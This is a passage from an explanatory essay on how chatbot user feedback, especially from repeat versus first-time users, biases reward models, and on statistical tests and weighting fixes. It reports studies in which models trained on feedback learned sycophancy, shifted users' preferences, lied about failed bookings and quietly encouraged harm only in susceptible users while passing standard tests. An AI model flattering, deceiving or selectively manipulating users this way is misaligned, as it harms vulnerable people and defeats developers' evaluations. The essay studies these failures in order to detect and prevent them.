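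Side-by-side choices don't solve this problem. They remove the effect of how generously each person rates, but people still judge both answers on a first reading. ziyunli, in *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI trained GPT-4o partly on such choices, which ChatGPT offered to users millions of times a day.

A developer's choice between AIs can depend on whether the ratings come from users' first sessions or later ones. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, the warmer AIs' lead shrank from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth. A developer who considered the warmer AI 6 points worse in other respects would therefore choose it based on the first-session ratings but reject it based on the twentieth-session ratings.

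*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that 11 leading models affirmed people's actions 50% more than humans did, even when people mentioned deceiving or manipulating someone. Sycophancy also raised people's trust in the AI. The paper argues that positive feedback can amplify sycophancy, and that greater trust and reliance may lead people to return to sycophantic models.

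*Position* (2026) describes how training on feedback could harm someone whose view of events is becoming unstable. If raters reward affirmation, a model may learn to endorse a person's interpretation when it should only comfort them. The person can then take ordinary supportive language as confirmation of a delusion. Such answers tend to do well in short evaluations because the harm appears later.

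There is therefore good evidence that one-off ratings are a cause of excessive warmth and flattery. It is less certain that they also lead to dependence. If users only tire of the flattery, they can leave or ask the chatbot to stop. They would become dependent if they still felt an urge to return after they stopped enjoying it, and the evidence for that is still modest. Neither of OpenAI's accounts reports effects on dependence or compares feedback from new and experienced users.

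After the incident, OpenAI said it would weight long-term satisfaction heavily. This may reduce the risk of dependence, depending on how the company measures satisfaction. Asking people months later whether ChatGPT has helped them would reveal some first impressions that had faded. Counting how often they return would have the same problem as other usage signals.

### When a model changes its raters

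A chatbot can also change what its users prefer, and then learn from the preferences it helped to create. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, analyse this problem mathematically. They use θ for a person's state of mind, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions, and let it change over time. In simplified form, two of the totals that an AI system could maximise are

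real-time reward = sum over t of R(a_t, θ_t)

initial reward = sum over t of R(a_t, θ_0)

Here a_t is the system's action at time t, and R is the rating a person in a given state of mind would give it. The real-time total uses the person's state of mind at each moment, while the initial total uses their starting state of mind throughout.

In one example, an AI can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob dislikes conspiracy theories at first and rates the first one −100, but it turns him into a believer, so he rates each later one +100. If doing nothing scores 0, showing him three in a row scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. A system that maximises real-time reward over three steps will therefore convert Bob, even though he objected at the start.

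A system that optimized only one step ahead would not influence Bob, because it would count only the −100. However, Carroll and colleagues show that shortening the horizon can create incentives for other kinds of influence.

Using only a person's initial preferences creates a different problem, which the researchers call reward lock-in. If Bob already believed in conspiracy theories when the system learned his preferences, it would keep showing them to him and ignore any doubts he developed later. The researchers compare eight ways of deciding which of a person's preferences should count. Each either allows undesirable influence or is so cautious that the system often does nothing.

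The same dilemma applies to feedback from first-time and repeat users. A person's first-session ratings reflect something like θ_0, and their later ratings reflect θ_t. Using only first-session ratings ignores what people have learned since, while using only recent ratings may reward a chatbot for having changed people in ways they would once have rejected.

A chatbot can learn a strategy like Bob's only if training rewards it for effects that appear several steps later. Nie and colleagues optimised only one reply at a time. But even without such a strategy, a loop can form over successive releases if each model changes the people whose feedback trains the next one.

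In a simple version of this loop, the developer gives each new release the level of warmth that users currently prefer, and their preference depends on the release they have been using:

next warmth = 1 + g × current warmth

The 1 is the warmth people prefer before any exposure, and g is how much each unit of warmth changes that preference. Starting from zero warmth with g at 0.5, successive releases have a warmth of 1, 1.5 and 1.75, approaching 2. If people tire of warmth and g is −0.5, the sequence is 1, 0.5 and 0.75, and settles at about 0.67. Warmth grows without limit only if g is 1 or more. None of these studies estimates g, so a developer can't use them to predict which pattern will occur.

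The mix of users giving feedback can also change while each person's preferences stay the same. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that some people who notice sycophancy stop using AI for emotional conversations and keep it for practical tasks. Suppose 60 of the 100 people who discuss their feelings with a chatbot like flattery and 40 dislike it. If 20 of those who dislike it stop doing so, the share who like it rises from 60% to 75%, and the next model is trained on feedback from a group that is more favourable to flattery.

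A third kind of loop doesn't require users to change. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the text before the reward model scored it, so that emojis couldn't affect the score. The average number of emojis still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the chatbot copied the style of earlier messages in the conversation. Training on logged conversations can therefore pass one model's habits on to the next.

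Such loops might help to explain a trend that Sharma and colleagues found in conversations Claude users had rated. Disempowerment potential became more common in these conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. It also became more common within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards those subjects can't explain the whole trend.

The rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it unfolded over several months. People may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or more vulnerable people may have started giving feedback. Better models also make fewer basic mistakes, so complaints about mistakes may have fallen, making other conversations a larger share of the sample. The researchers couldn't separate these explanations.

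### Learning which users to flatter

A model that can tell its users apart can please a dependent minority without displeasing everyone else. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using other AI models to play the users. In repeated rounds, they had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model, talk to these users, collected positive and negative feedback, and trained it to produce more of what the users approved of.

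When every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, the model learned it within a few rounds. It encouraged users to abuse drugs, told them that failed travel bookings had succeeded, and agreed with extreme political opinions.

The researchers then made only some of the users in a therapy setting susceptible, by giving them background descriptions that implied they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. Other users' descriptions implied that they made their own decisions. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them and give everyone else appropriate advice. It could also do this when no user was described as gullible.

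An example with invented approval rates shows why such a small group is enough:

| Strategy | Approval from the susceptible 2% | Approval from the other 98% | Overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give everyone careful advice | 30% | 70% | 69.2% |
| Encourage everyone | 90% | 20% | 21.4% |
| Encourage only susceptible users | 90% | 70% | 70.4% |

Targeting wins because it costs the model nothing with the other users. The susceptible group doesn't need to outvote anyone or rate unusually often.

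Targeting is also hard to detect from averages. In this example it raises overall approval by only 1.2 percentage points, which a developer might welcome as an improvement. In the simulations with 2% susceptible users, the trained model and the original did not differ on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

Williams and colleagues tried two ways to prevent the behaviour. Mixing in ordinary safety training data had little effect, even when it made up as much as 75% of the data, although it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Having another AI remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better but not reliably. In the booking setting, it stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model learned to talk people out of travelling instead.

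Targeting is easier with feedback from users than with feedback from paid annotators. A model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer, but users reveal a great deal about themselves in conversation. A chatbot with memory can use that information in later sessions, so a repeat user could be easier to target than a first-time user, even if both are equally susceptible.

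The simulations show what training can produce if some users reward harmful advice, but not how many real users do. All the users were simulated, and the researchers built in the susceptible users' preferences. They found similar behaviour in other models with up to 27 billion parameters, which are still small by current standards. They tried training over conversations of up to ten steps, but that training was too unstable to produce significantly more harm than training over one or two steps.

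Later studies of deployed systems give a less alarming but incomplete picture. The chatbot that Han and colleagues trained on heart reactions learned to say goodbye too often, a much milder fault than encouraging drug abuse. Reward models can use clues in a conversation to recognise what kind it is, and a chatbot could use the same clues to treat some users differently, but Nie and colleagues don't report that theirs did.

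Sharma and colleagues studied real conversations with Claude and found disempowerment potential more often when people showed signs of vulnerability. Claude may have treated these people differently, or they may have asked it for validation and decisions more often. A developer could separate these explanations by sending a model the same request with only the user's background changed, as Williams and colleagues did to illustrate the targeting in their simulations.

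## How to detect differences between new and returning raters

A developer can look for a gap between first-time and repeat users in the ratings it already has, or it can run an experiment. Existing ratings are easy to analyse, but a gap in them could have several explanations. Experiments rule out more of these explanations, and the most convincing are those in which the developer randomly chooses who gets experience with the system.

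### Comparing groups of users

The simplest test is to compare average ratings between groups of users. The developer should group them by tenure and, separately, by activity level. Using ratings from the same week and model version rules out shifting norms and model updates as explanations for a gap. If the ratings also come from the same kind of task, differences in what heavy users work on can't explain much of the gap. But the comparison can't show whether repeat users changed or were different from the start.

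Averages pooled over several years are less reliable still. *Averaging Gone Wrong* (Barbosa, Cosley and colleagues, 2016) found that average comment length on Reddit fell from 204 in 2008 to 176 in 2014 (presumably in characters), because newer users wrote shorter comments and came to outnumber the older ones. Among people who joined in 2008, average length rose from 198 to 229, and it also rose for each of the other sign-up years the researchers could follow. The fall in the overall average could therefore be mistaken for people making less effort over time.

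Even when people are grouped by sign-up year, users leaving can look like individuals changing. Barbosa and colleagues found that within each year's group, the number of posts per active user increased with tenure. When they also split the groups by how long people eventually stayed, the increase disappeared. The average had risen because less active people left, and those who remained had posted a lot from the beginning. Comment length still increased after the same split, so that change did happen within individuals.

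### Following the same people

A stronger test compares each person with themselves. Statisticians do this with user fixed effects, which give every person a constant of their own:

rating = person's constant + δ × earlier sessions + noise

Here δ is the average change in a person's rating with each additional session. Suppose Ana gives 3.0 stars in her first session and 3.2 in her tenth, Ben gives 4.5 and then 4.7, and Cal gives 2.0 and never returns. The average rises by 0.78 stars, from 3.17 to 3.95, but Ana's and Ben's ratings each rose by only 0.2. Fixed effects recover the 0.2 because they remove differences between people.

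They also leave out Cal, because one session can't show a change. Hicke and Tomlinson had to drop people with fewer than four active days when they compared the first and last quarters of each person's time on Copilot. The test therefore applies only to people who stay, who may change differently than the others would have.

Fixed effects control for stable differences between people, but not for changes that affect both a person's use and their ratings. Someone who starts a job with tasks a chatbot handles well may use it more and rate it higher, even if the extra sessions didn't change their opinion.

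An experiment at Pandora, an internet radio service, shows how large this kind of error can be. In *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*, Goli, Huang and colleagues (2024) randomly varied how many ads almost 35 million listeners heard over 21 months. Among people who were already listening when the experiment began, each additional ad per hour reduced listening time by about 2.3%. The researchers also estimated this effect without the experiment, using fixed effects on listeners who had received the usual number of ads, and got 6.6%, almost three times the experimental estimate.

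This is probably because advertisers limited how often one person could hear an ad. People who listened for many hours used up their ads and heard fewer per hour, so fewer ads seemed to cause more listening. Ratings could mislead in a similar way, because satisfied people tend to have more sessions. Controlling for more background information doesn't necessarily help. In a different comparison, between listeners rather than within them, controlling for age, postcode and earlier listening moved the estimate further from the experimental result.

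### Tenure, calendar date and sign-up date

No amount of data, however long people are followed, can separate the effects of tenure, calendar date and sign-up date, because tenure always equals the calendar date minus the sign-up date. Demographers call this the age-period-cohort problem, because age is likewise the current year minus the year of birth.

Suppose a developer sees these average ratings:

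| Signed up in | Rating in January | Rating in February | Rating in March |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 3.5 | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| February | – | 3.5 | 3.6 |
| March | – | – | 3.5 |

One explanation is that each person's ratings rise by 0.1 stars with each month of tenure. Another is that tenure has no effect, but everyone's ratings rise by 0.1 stars each month because the norm is shifting, and each month's newcomers are 0.1 stars stricter than the previous month's. Both fit every number in the table exactly.

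*Systematic simulation of age-period-cohort analysis* (2023) sets out the algebra behind this. In the terms used here,

tenure − calendar date + sign-up date = 0

so a developer can add any multiple of the left side to a prediction without changing it. If the effect of tenure goes up by s per month, the effect of the date goes down by s and the effect of the sign-up date goes up by s, the fit is identical. User fixed effects don't help, because a person's sign-up date never changes and their tenure and the calendar date advance together. Counting sessions instead of months breaks the link with the calendar, but people choose how many sessions to have, which brings back the problem of satisfied people using the system more.

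Only the straight-line parts of the three effects are impossible to separate. *Constraints in Random Effects Age-Period-Cohort Models* (2019) explains that data can reveal bends and jumps without further assumptions. The developer can therefore detect a jump in everyone's ratings on one date, like the one Koren found at Netflix. The developer can also detect a drop in enjoyment that is steep in the first week of use and then levels off, although its overall slope remains uncertain. Estimating that slope requires an assumption from outside the data, such as that people who signed up in different months would have rated alike.

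Model updates make that assumption harder to defend. Someone who signed up in January may have used three versions of a chatbot by June, while someone who signed up in June has used only the latest. Even if both rate the same answer on the same day, the difference between their ratings combines the effects of general experience and memories of particular versions. The developer could keep a random group of users on an old version, but those users would miss any improvements and safety fixes.

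Experimenters at other companies also struggle with products that keep changing during a long experiment. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities, lists this among the open problems. It also notes that an algorithm that keeps learning from new data can change without any deliberate update.

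### Anchor responses

One way to remove the effect of updates is to have people judge answers that never change. The developer saves a set of requests and answers, called anchors, and mixes them into the answers it asks users at different stages to rate. If repeat users rate an anchor higher than first-time users do, the difference can't come from a better model or a shift towards easier requests.

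People may remember an anchor and repeat their earlier rating. To avoid this, the developer can split the anchors into two sets and randomly assign each person one set to rate early and the other to rate later. Every anchor then gets ratings from both stages, but nobody rates it twice.

Anchors can also help to tell scale drift from a change in taste, if they differ in the right ways:

| Anchor | First session | Later, with scale drift | Later, if people tire of warmth |
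|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and plain | 4.0 | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| Correct and warm | 4.4 | 4.7 | 4.1 |
| Plain, with a wrong sum | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.0 |

If ratings rise by 0.3 for every anchor, drift is a more plausible explanation than people valuing all the answers more, because few people come to value a wrong sum. A fall in ratings for the warm answer alone suggests a change in taste.

An anchor's text stays the same, so updates don't change the answer being rated. But people's expectations still rise with updates, and the anchor's facts go out of date. People may also judge an answer to somebody else's question less carefully than an answer they needed.

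### Rotating panels

A developer can also hold the calendar date constant by keeping a panel of raters and replacing part of it each month. In the fourth month, members who have just joined and members who have been rating since the beginning all rate the same answers in the same week. The US Current Population Survey uses the same structure.

The source of new members affects what the panel measures. If they have just signed up for the chatbot, they differ from older members in tenure, sign-up date and practice at rating, all at once. If the developer instead draws new members at random from existing users, it can compare people with the same tenure who have been rating for different lengths of time. A gap between their ratings would come from practice at rating or from some members dropping out of the panel.

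To check for bias from dropout, the developer can compare the first ratings of members who stayed with those of members who left. As with McAuley and Leskovec's reviewers, this can miss differences that develop later. Paying members to finish, including those who have stopped using the chatbot, would reduce dropout itself.

### Deciding at random who gets experience

Random assignment can separate the effect of tenure from the effects of sign-up date and rating date. Suppose 2,000 people join a waiting list for a new chatbot. The developer admits a random half in January and the rest on April 1, then asks everyone to rate the same answers at the end of that day. Chance alone determined each person's sign-up date, so the groups should otherwise be alike, and they rate on the same date. Any difference in ratings too large to be luck therefore comes from the January group's three extra months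 of access.

The developer has to ask everyone it admitted in January, including people who gave up after a day, or selection will again bias the comparison. The people who waited may have used other chatbots in the meantime, so the experiment measures the effect of having this system instead of whatever people would otherwise have used.

Few companies can delay access to a product that is already public. Kirk and colleagues compared a month of sessions with a single session, but didn't randomly assign people to the two. It is easier to randomise which existing users see a particular behaviour, such as a warmer style.

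### Google's method

Google developed a way to do this for search ads, to find out whether showing more or worse ads teaches people to ignore them. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes the method, which also works for other kinds of learning. It identifies people by cookies, small files that let a website recognise a browser.

The experiment starts by giving two random groups of cookies the ordinary version, A. Any difference between the groups at this stage means something has gone wrong with the setup. For the next few months, one group gets the changed version, B, while the other stays on A. Finally, both groups get A again. Since they now see the same thing, any remaining difference in behaviour must come from what they experienced before.

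This final comparison is necessary because the gap between A and B can change over time for reasons unrelated to learning, such as the season or an update elsewhere in the system. Hohnhold and colleagues found that these changes were often larger than the learning effect and were practically impossible to correct for with a statistical model.

The drawback is that the developer gets no result until the experiment is over. Google therefore added another group that gets B for only one day. Each day, Google draws a new random set of cookies for this group from a large pool that almost always gets A. The company can then compare, on any day, people who have had B for weeks with people who are seeing it for the first time. Both groups see B on the same date, so the difference between them shows how much people have learned so far.

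For a chatbot, B might be the warmer style. If 80% of ratings from the one-day group are thumbs-up, compared with 74% from people who have had the style for two months, long exposure has lowered approval by 6 percentage points. The result wouldn't show how complete newcomers react, because the one-day group is mostly repeat users who are new to the warmer style.

After each of ten changes to Google's ads, people's willingness to click moved towards a new level along a roughly exponential curve, quickly at first and then more slowly. Whether it rose or fell depended on the quality of the ads people had seen or clicked before, according to *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015). Google later halved the number of ads in mobile search.

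The method has two weaknesses that matter for ratings. People who delete their cookies can move between groups, which makes the learning effect look smaller. If B drives some people away, those who remain after two months are no longer comparable to the one-day group. Developers should check whether equal shares of both groups are still active before attributing a gap to learning.

### Estimating novelty effects

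Most companies run simpler experiments, in which one group gets a change and another doesn't. The effect of a change may fade as its novelty wears off, or grow as people get used to it. Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Novelty and Primacy*, estimate this at Microsoft with a method called difference-in-differences:

learning by week t = (T_t − T_1) − (C_t − C_1)

T is the average in the group with the change, C is the average in the group without it, and the subscript is the week. Suppose a warmer chatbot gets 82% thumbs-up in the first week and 80% in the fourth, while the ordinary one gets 76% and then 77%. The formula gives (80 − 82) − (77 − 76), or −3, so the warmer chatbot's lead fell from 6 points to 3.

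This design needs only two groups. A design that measures learning by starting a new group each day or week splits the same people into smaller groups. It also can't use the similarity between a person's behaviour in one week and the next. If there are 14 groups and the correlation between a person's results in two periods is 0.5, the variance of the two-group estimate is one-seventh that of the 14-group estimate.

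This method also assumes that the change would have had the same effect every week if people had learned nothing. If people like a warmer chatbot more at weekends, a test that starts on a Saturday will show a decline unrelated to novelty. The automatic detector described in *Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments* (2018) has this problem because it looks only for effects that shrink from day to day.

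Plotting the effect against the number of days on which people have seen the change can also mislead. Sadeghi and colleagues point out that people who have seen it on the most days are probably the most loyal users, so a trend may only show that loyal users react differently.

One of their examples shows how easily a usage signal can mislead. Microsoft replaced a link to Outlook.com on its news page with a button that opened a mail app. Clicks rose by 28%, but the increase shrank rapidly from day to day. The researchers believe people kept clicking because they expected their usual email page. Microsoft stopped the test early to avoid annoying users.

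It is harder to say how long a test should run. Participants in the workshop described by Sigerson and colleagues agreed that novelty effects are common but that effects rarely change direction. Netflix would have made the same decision after two weeks as after two months in 95% of 200 tests.

The exceptions include changes to the quality of what people see, so they are relevant to flattery. Facebook removed some filters against clickbait and similar material for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. At Pandora, the effect of extra ads after 21 months was three times what a month-long test would have found. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* reports a later experiment there, in which the effect on listening took more than a year to stabilise. These studies measured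 use, not ratings, which might take less or more time to stabilise.

### Heavy-user bias in short tests

Short tests also over-represent heavy users, even when they assign people at random, because heavy users are more likely to visit while the test is running. *On Heavy-user Bias in A/B Testing* (Wang, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a website with 200 users, half of whom visit every day and half of whom have a 50% chance of visiting each day. A one-day test will include about 150 people, and about two-thirds of them will be heavy users.

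In general, someone who visits with probability p each day has this chance of appearing in a test of k days:

1 − (1 − p)^k

A two-week test will include every daily user but only 38% of people who visit on one day in 30. Wang and colleagues show that when a population includes many very light users, the resulting bias is roughly inversely proportional to the length of the test, so doubling the length reduces the bias by only about half.

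They propose a correction based on a statistical method called the jackknife. It compares the result of the full test with the result from one day fewer and works out where the trend is heading:

corrected result = k × result from k days − (k − 1) × result from k − 1 days

Suppose a change appears to add 11.3 thumbs-up per 1,000 users per day in a 14-day test, and 11.4 when the developer leaves out one day. The corrected result is 14 × 11.3 − 13 × 11.4, or 10. Wang and colleagues leave out each day in turn and average the resulting estimates. In a simulation with a true effect of 0.333, this correction reduced an overestimate of 0.022 to almost nothing. When they added a novelty effect to the simulation, the correction reduced the error from 0.037 to 0.013.

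The correction assumes that the change doesn't affect how often people visit. Wang and colleagues say this holds for most experiments, but it would fail for a chatbot feature that fosters dependence, which developers might most want to study. Comparing the number of active days in the two groups would show whether the assumption fails. The correction also can't be used to learn much about people who never appear during the test. Sigerson and colleagues still listed this bias as an open problem in 2026.

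### Testing the reward model itself

A gap in ratings matters for training only if it changes what the reward model learns. A developer can test this by training one reward model on first-time users' feedback and another on repeat users' feedback, then comparing how they score the same pairs of answers.

The two sets of feedback should come from the same weeks and the same versions of the chatbot. They should contain equal numbers of comparisons from equal numbers of people, because a reward model with more data can learn finer distinctions. They should also have the same mix of topics, or the models may differ only because repeat users ask more programming questions. The test is also worth repeating without matching topics, since the developer's real training data will contain the difference in topics.

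Raw scores from two reward models aren't comparable, since only the differences between a model's scores matter. The developer should compare which answer each model prefers and by how much. It also needs to know how often two such models would disagree by chance, which it can estimate by dividing all the users at random into two groups and training a model on each. If the first-time and repeat models disagree on 12% of answer pairs, there is little sign of a real difference if the random models disagree on 11%, but a strong sign if they disagree on only 4%.

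To test whether repeat users' feedback favours dependence, we can compare pairs of answers that differ only in whether they encourage reliance. Suppose someone asks how to tell a flatmate that they are moving out. Both answers give the same advice, but one ends by suggesting that the person write a first draft themselves, and the other by offering to write all their difficult messages from now on. If a reward model trained on first-time users' feedback prefers the offer in 45% of such pairs, and one trained on repeat users' feedback prefers it in 58%, repeat users' feedback has moved the reward model towards reliance.

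The same result could occur if the repeat model simply scores longer or friendlier answers higher, so the developer should also include pairs that differ only in length or only in warmth. A steering vector like the one Kirk and colleagues used could generate many pairs quickly. But theirs changed sycophancy along with warmth, so people would have to check that the answers in each pair differed in just one respect.

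The first-time and repeat models may differ because repeat users changed or because they were different all along. To help tell these apart, the developer can take the first-session feedback of everyone who started in the same week, wait three months, split it by whether the user came back, and train a reward model on each part. Nobody had any experience when they gave this feedback, so a difference beyond chance can only reflect who returned. If these two models agree but the first-time and repeat models don't, the more likely cause is something that happened after the first session.

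### How many ratings a test needs

Even a real gap will be hard to see with too few ratings. Suppose first-time users give a thumbs-up 80% of the time when they rate, and a developer wants to detect whether repeat users do so 83% of the time. For an 80% chance of detecting a gap of size d at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × p × (1 − p) / d²

ratings. With p at 0.80 and d at 0.03, this comes to about 2,790. The formula uses the first group's variance for both groups, which makes the answer slightly cautious.

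It also assumes that the ratings are independent, as they would be if everyone rated once. When people rate more than once, the required number grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of ratings per person and ρ is the correlation between them. With ten ratings each and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 3.7, so each group needs about 10,300 ratings from 1,030 people. More ratings per person soon stop helping. Even if everyone rated without limit, the developer would need about 840 people in each group.

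The same correlation helps when the developer follows the same people over time. If each person rates once in their first session and once later, about 1,950 people are enough, compared with 5,580 in two separate groups.

A popular chatbot can easily collect this many ratings, but not every product can. The software developers in *Reading Between the Lines* rated 0.6% of turns, and at that rate 10,300 ratings would require about 1.7 million turns. Detecting an effect confined to a few users takes far more data. If 2% of users became 30 percentage points more likely to approve and nobody else changed, the overall approval rate would rise by only 0.6 points. Detecting that would take 25 times as many ratings, or about 70,000 independent ones in each group. A developer worried about a vulnerable minority would do better to identify those users and study them directly.

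### The privacy cost

Almost all of these tests require the developer to know which ratings came from the same person, or at least how much experience each person had. Linking a person's ratings creates a record of what they asked and how they felt about the answers over months or years. With a companion chatbot, that record could be intimate, and removing the person's name may not hide who they are if they described their life in detail.

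Hicke and Tomlinson's study shows some ways to limit the risk. Microsoft automatically removed details such as email addresses and financial information, and replaced identities with anonymous codes. The researchers worked in a secure computing environment and reported only figures that combined data from more than 200 users. These measures protect users' privacy from readers of the study, but the company still has to hold the linked conversations.

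Weaker identifiers protect people's privacy better but are less accurate. Hicke and Tomlinson had only scrambled IP addresses to identify users in WildChat, so they excluded addresses linked to more than three countries, states or languages, as well as the busiest ones. This removed 677,000 conversations, and some errors in linking people remained.

Misclassifying users as first-time or repeat usually makes the measured gap between the two groups smaller than the true gap. If 30% of apparent first-time users are repeat users with a new identifier, a true gap of 3 points appears as 2.1, and the developer needs about twice as many ratings to detect it.

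Some tests need less information about raters than others. To train separate reward models, a developer could label each rating with a broad category, such as "first session" or "more than ten sessions", and discard the person's identity. Google's method uses cookies to keep people in their groups, but Hohnhold and colleagues measured learning only for whole groups. Without identities, a developer can't follow individuals or tell whether 30 ratings came from one person or 30, so it can't calculate how certain the result is. It could store the number of ratings each person gave instead of their identity, but an unusual number might identify someone.

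Asking permission is fairer to users, but it affects who takes part. People who let a company link their ratings for a year probably trust it more than those who refuse, and may also like its chatbot more.

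## How to correct the training data and the reward model

A developer that finds a gap between first-time and repeat users' feedback can change which feedback it trains on, how much each piece counts, or what it asks people to judge. The right correction depends on the cause. For example, giving frequent raters less weight doesn't correct for the missing feedback of people who never rate. A third problem, answers that seem good until someone acts on them, is largely unrelated to either.

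### Caps and weights for frequent raters

In the earlier example, 900 light users each submitted one comparison and 100 heavy users each submitted 30. The warmer answer won in the pooled data, although the average person was more likely to choose the neutral one. The simplest remedy is to cap how many comparisons count from each person. A stricter one is to weight each comparison by 1/n, where n is the number of comparisons that person submitted, as biostatisticians do when cluster size is informative.

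| Rule | Heavy users' share of the total weight | Share choosing the warmer answer |
|---|---|---|
| Every comparison counts once | 77% | 63.1% |
| At most five comparisons per person | 36% | 50.7% |
| Each comparison has a weight of 1/n | 10% | 43% |

A cap is easy to apply, but its level is arbitrary and can change which answer wins. With a cap of four instead of five, the warmer answer would lose with 49.2%.

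If the developer keeps only five of a person's 30 comparisons, it matters which five. The first five would mostly reflect early impressions, and the last five would reflect the views of someone with much more experience. A random five avoids favouring either. Better still, the developer can keep all 30 and give each a weight of 1/6, which limits the person's influence to the same level without discarding data.

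To apply the weights, the developer multiplies each comparison's loss by its weight, so that training minimises

−sum of w × log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

With w = 1/n, the neutral answer gets the higher score.

Unequal weights usually make an estimate less precise. A standard measure of the loss is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted comparisons that would give the same precision:

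(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

The weights in the example sum to 1,000 and their squares sum to about 903, so the effective sample size falls from 3,900 to about 1,107, which raises the standard error of the warmer answer's share from about 0.8 to 1.5 percentage points.

This calculation assumes that a heavy user's 30 comparisons are independent. If each person always makes the same choice, reweighting instead reduces the standard error from about 3.5 points to 1.5.

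Weights based on a person's total number of comparisons can go wrong when people ask about different topics. Suppose again that light users ask only everyday questions, while each heavy user makes 27 comparisons about programming and three about everyday questions. With a weight of 1/30 per comparison, a heavy user has only a tenth of a light user's influence on everyday questions, and the warmer answer's share there is 40.3%. If the developer instead counts n separately for each topic, everyone has equal influence on everyday questions and the share is 43%.

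Developers already have the tools for this kind of adjustment. For example, Nie and colleagues cap each character's share of their sample and could cap each user's share in the same way. But any such cap gives people who want more influence a reason to open several accounts, and it can't add the views of people who submit no feedback.

### Weighting for selective rating

When some opinions are less likely than others to produce a rating, the developer can give more weight to the ratings that were unlikely. Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, adapted this method, inverse-propensity weighting, to recommender systems. A propensity is the probability that the developer receives a particular rating. For N people, the estimated average is

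(1 / N) × sum over people who rated of (rating / propensity)

This works because someone with true rating y and propensity p contributes y / p with probability p and nothing otherwise. Their average contribution is p × y / p = y, so the estimate is right on average.

In the earlier example, 20% of 45 satisfied people and 10% of 20 dissatisfied people rated a chatbot, giving nine scores of 80 and two of 40. Their mean was 72.7, although the true mean was 67.7. Weighting lets each satisfied rater stand for five people and each dissatisfied rater for ten:

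(9 × 5 × 80 + 2 × 10 × 40) / 65 = 67.7

Chance can distort this estimate when there are few ratings. If three dissatisfied people happen to rate instead of two, the estimate rises to 73.8 even though the extra score is bad, because the weights now add up to 75 but the formula still divides by 65. Schnabel and colleagues also describe a version that divides by the sum of the weights, which gives a more sensible 64 here. This version has a small bias, but its estimates often vary less from sample to sample.

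The same weights can be used to train a reward model. *Going Beyond Popularity and Positivity Bias* (2024) describes the usual approach for recommenders, which is to divide the prediction error for each rating by the rating's propensity.

The difficulty is finding the propensities. A developer can easily measure how often daily and monthly users rate, but it can't see how many dissatisfied people stayed silent. Schnabel and colleagues solve this with a small random sample of opinions and Bayes' rule:

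P(rates | dissatisfied) = P(dissatisfied | rates) × P(rates) / P(dissatisfied)

In the example, 11 of the 65 people rated, and two of those 11 are dissatisfied. If a random survey finds that 20 in 65 people are dissatisfied, the formula gives the correct propensity of 10% for dissatisfied people. The survey alone would be enough to estimate average satisfaction, but with the propensities the developer can also correct a much larger collection of volunteered ratings and train on it.

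Schnabel and colleagues tested propensity weighting on the LaunchCast song ratings. They estimated propensities from 5% of the ratings that listeners gave to random songs, then trained one recommender with weights and one without. On the other 95% of those ratings, weighting reduced the mean squared error from 1.89 to 0.99.

Their second method needs no random sample. It uses known characteristics, such as a person's age or whether a shop promoted a product, to predict who will rate what. In a simulated coat shop with 290 participants, it reduced the error from 1.20 to 1.09. The method assumes that those characteristics explain why ratings are missing, so it would fail for a chatbot if people press thumbs-down mainly because they are annoyed.

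In simulations by Schnabel and colleagues, even poorly estimated propensities did no worse than treating every rating as equally likely. But *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020), a survey, says that the method removes bias only if the propensities are properly specified, and that checking this is still an open problem for selection bias. Very small propensities also make estimates unstable. If only 1% of dissatisfied people rate, each of their ratings counts for 100 people, and one accidental tap can distort the result. Developers therefore often limit the largest weights, which makes the estimates more stable but adds some bias.

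Weighting can't correct for people who never rate, because their propensity is zero and the method requires every propensity to be above zero. If none of the 20 dissatisfied people ever rates, every score the developer receives is 80, and the developer can't tell from the ratings that anyone disagrees. Logs don't show which users never rate and which rate once a year. Both kinds were probably among the many software developers in *Reading Between the Lines* who rated nothing. The developer has to ask a random sample of users who haven't rated, and make answering easy or worth their time.

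### Offsets for different uses of the scale

If people agree about the answers but use the rating scale differently, the reward model can estimate how generous each group is. For thumbs ratings, this means fitting

P(thumbs-up) = σ(group offset + answer's score)

and then using only the answer's score to train the chatbot. In the earlier example, the worse answer, B, won because generous repeat users gave most of its ratings. A model with group offsets would correctly score A 0.5 higher.

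This works only if both groups rate some of the same answers, or the answers are linked in some other way. If first-time users rate only A and repeat users rate only B, the developer can't tell whether a higher rating reflects a better answer or a more generous group. The developer can create overlap by randomly showing some answers to both groups.

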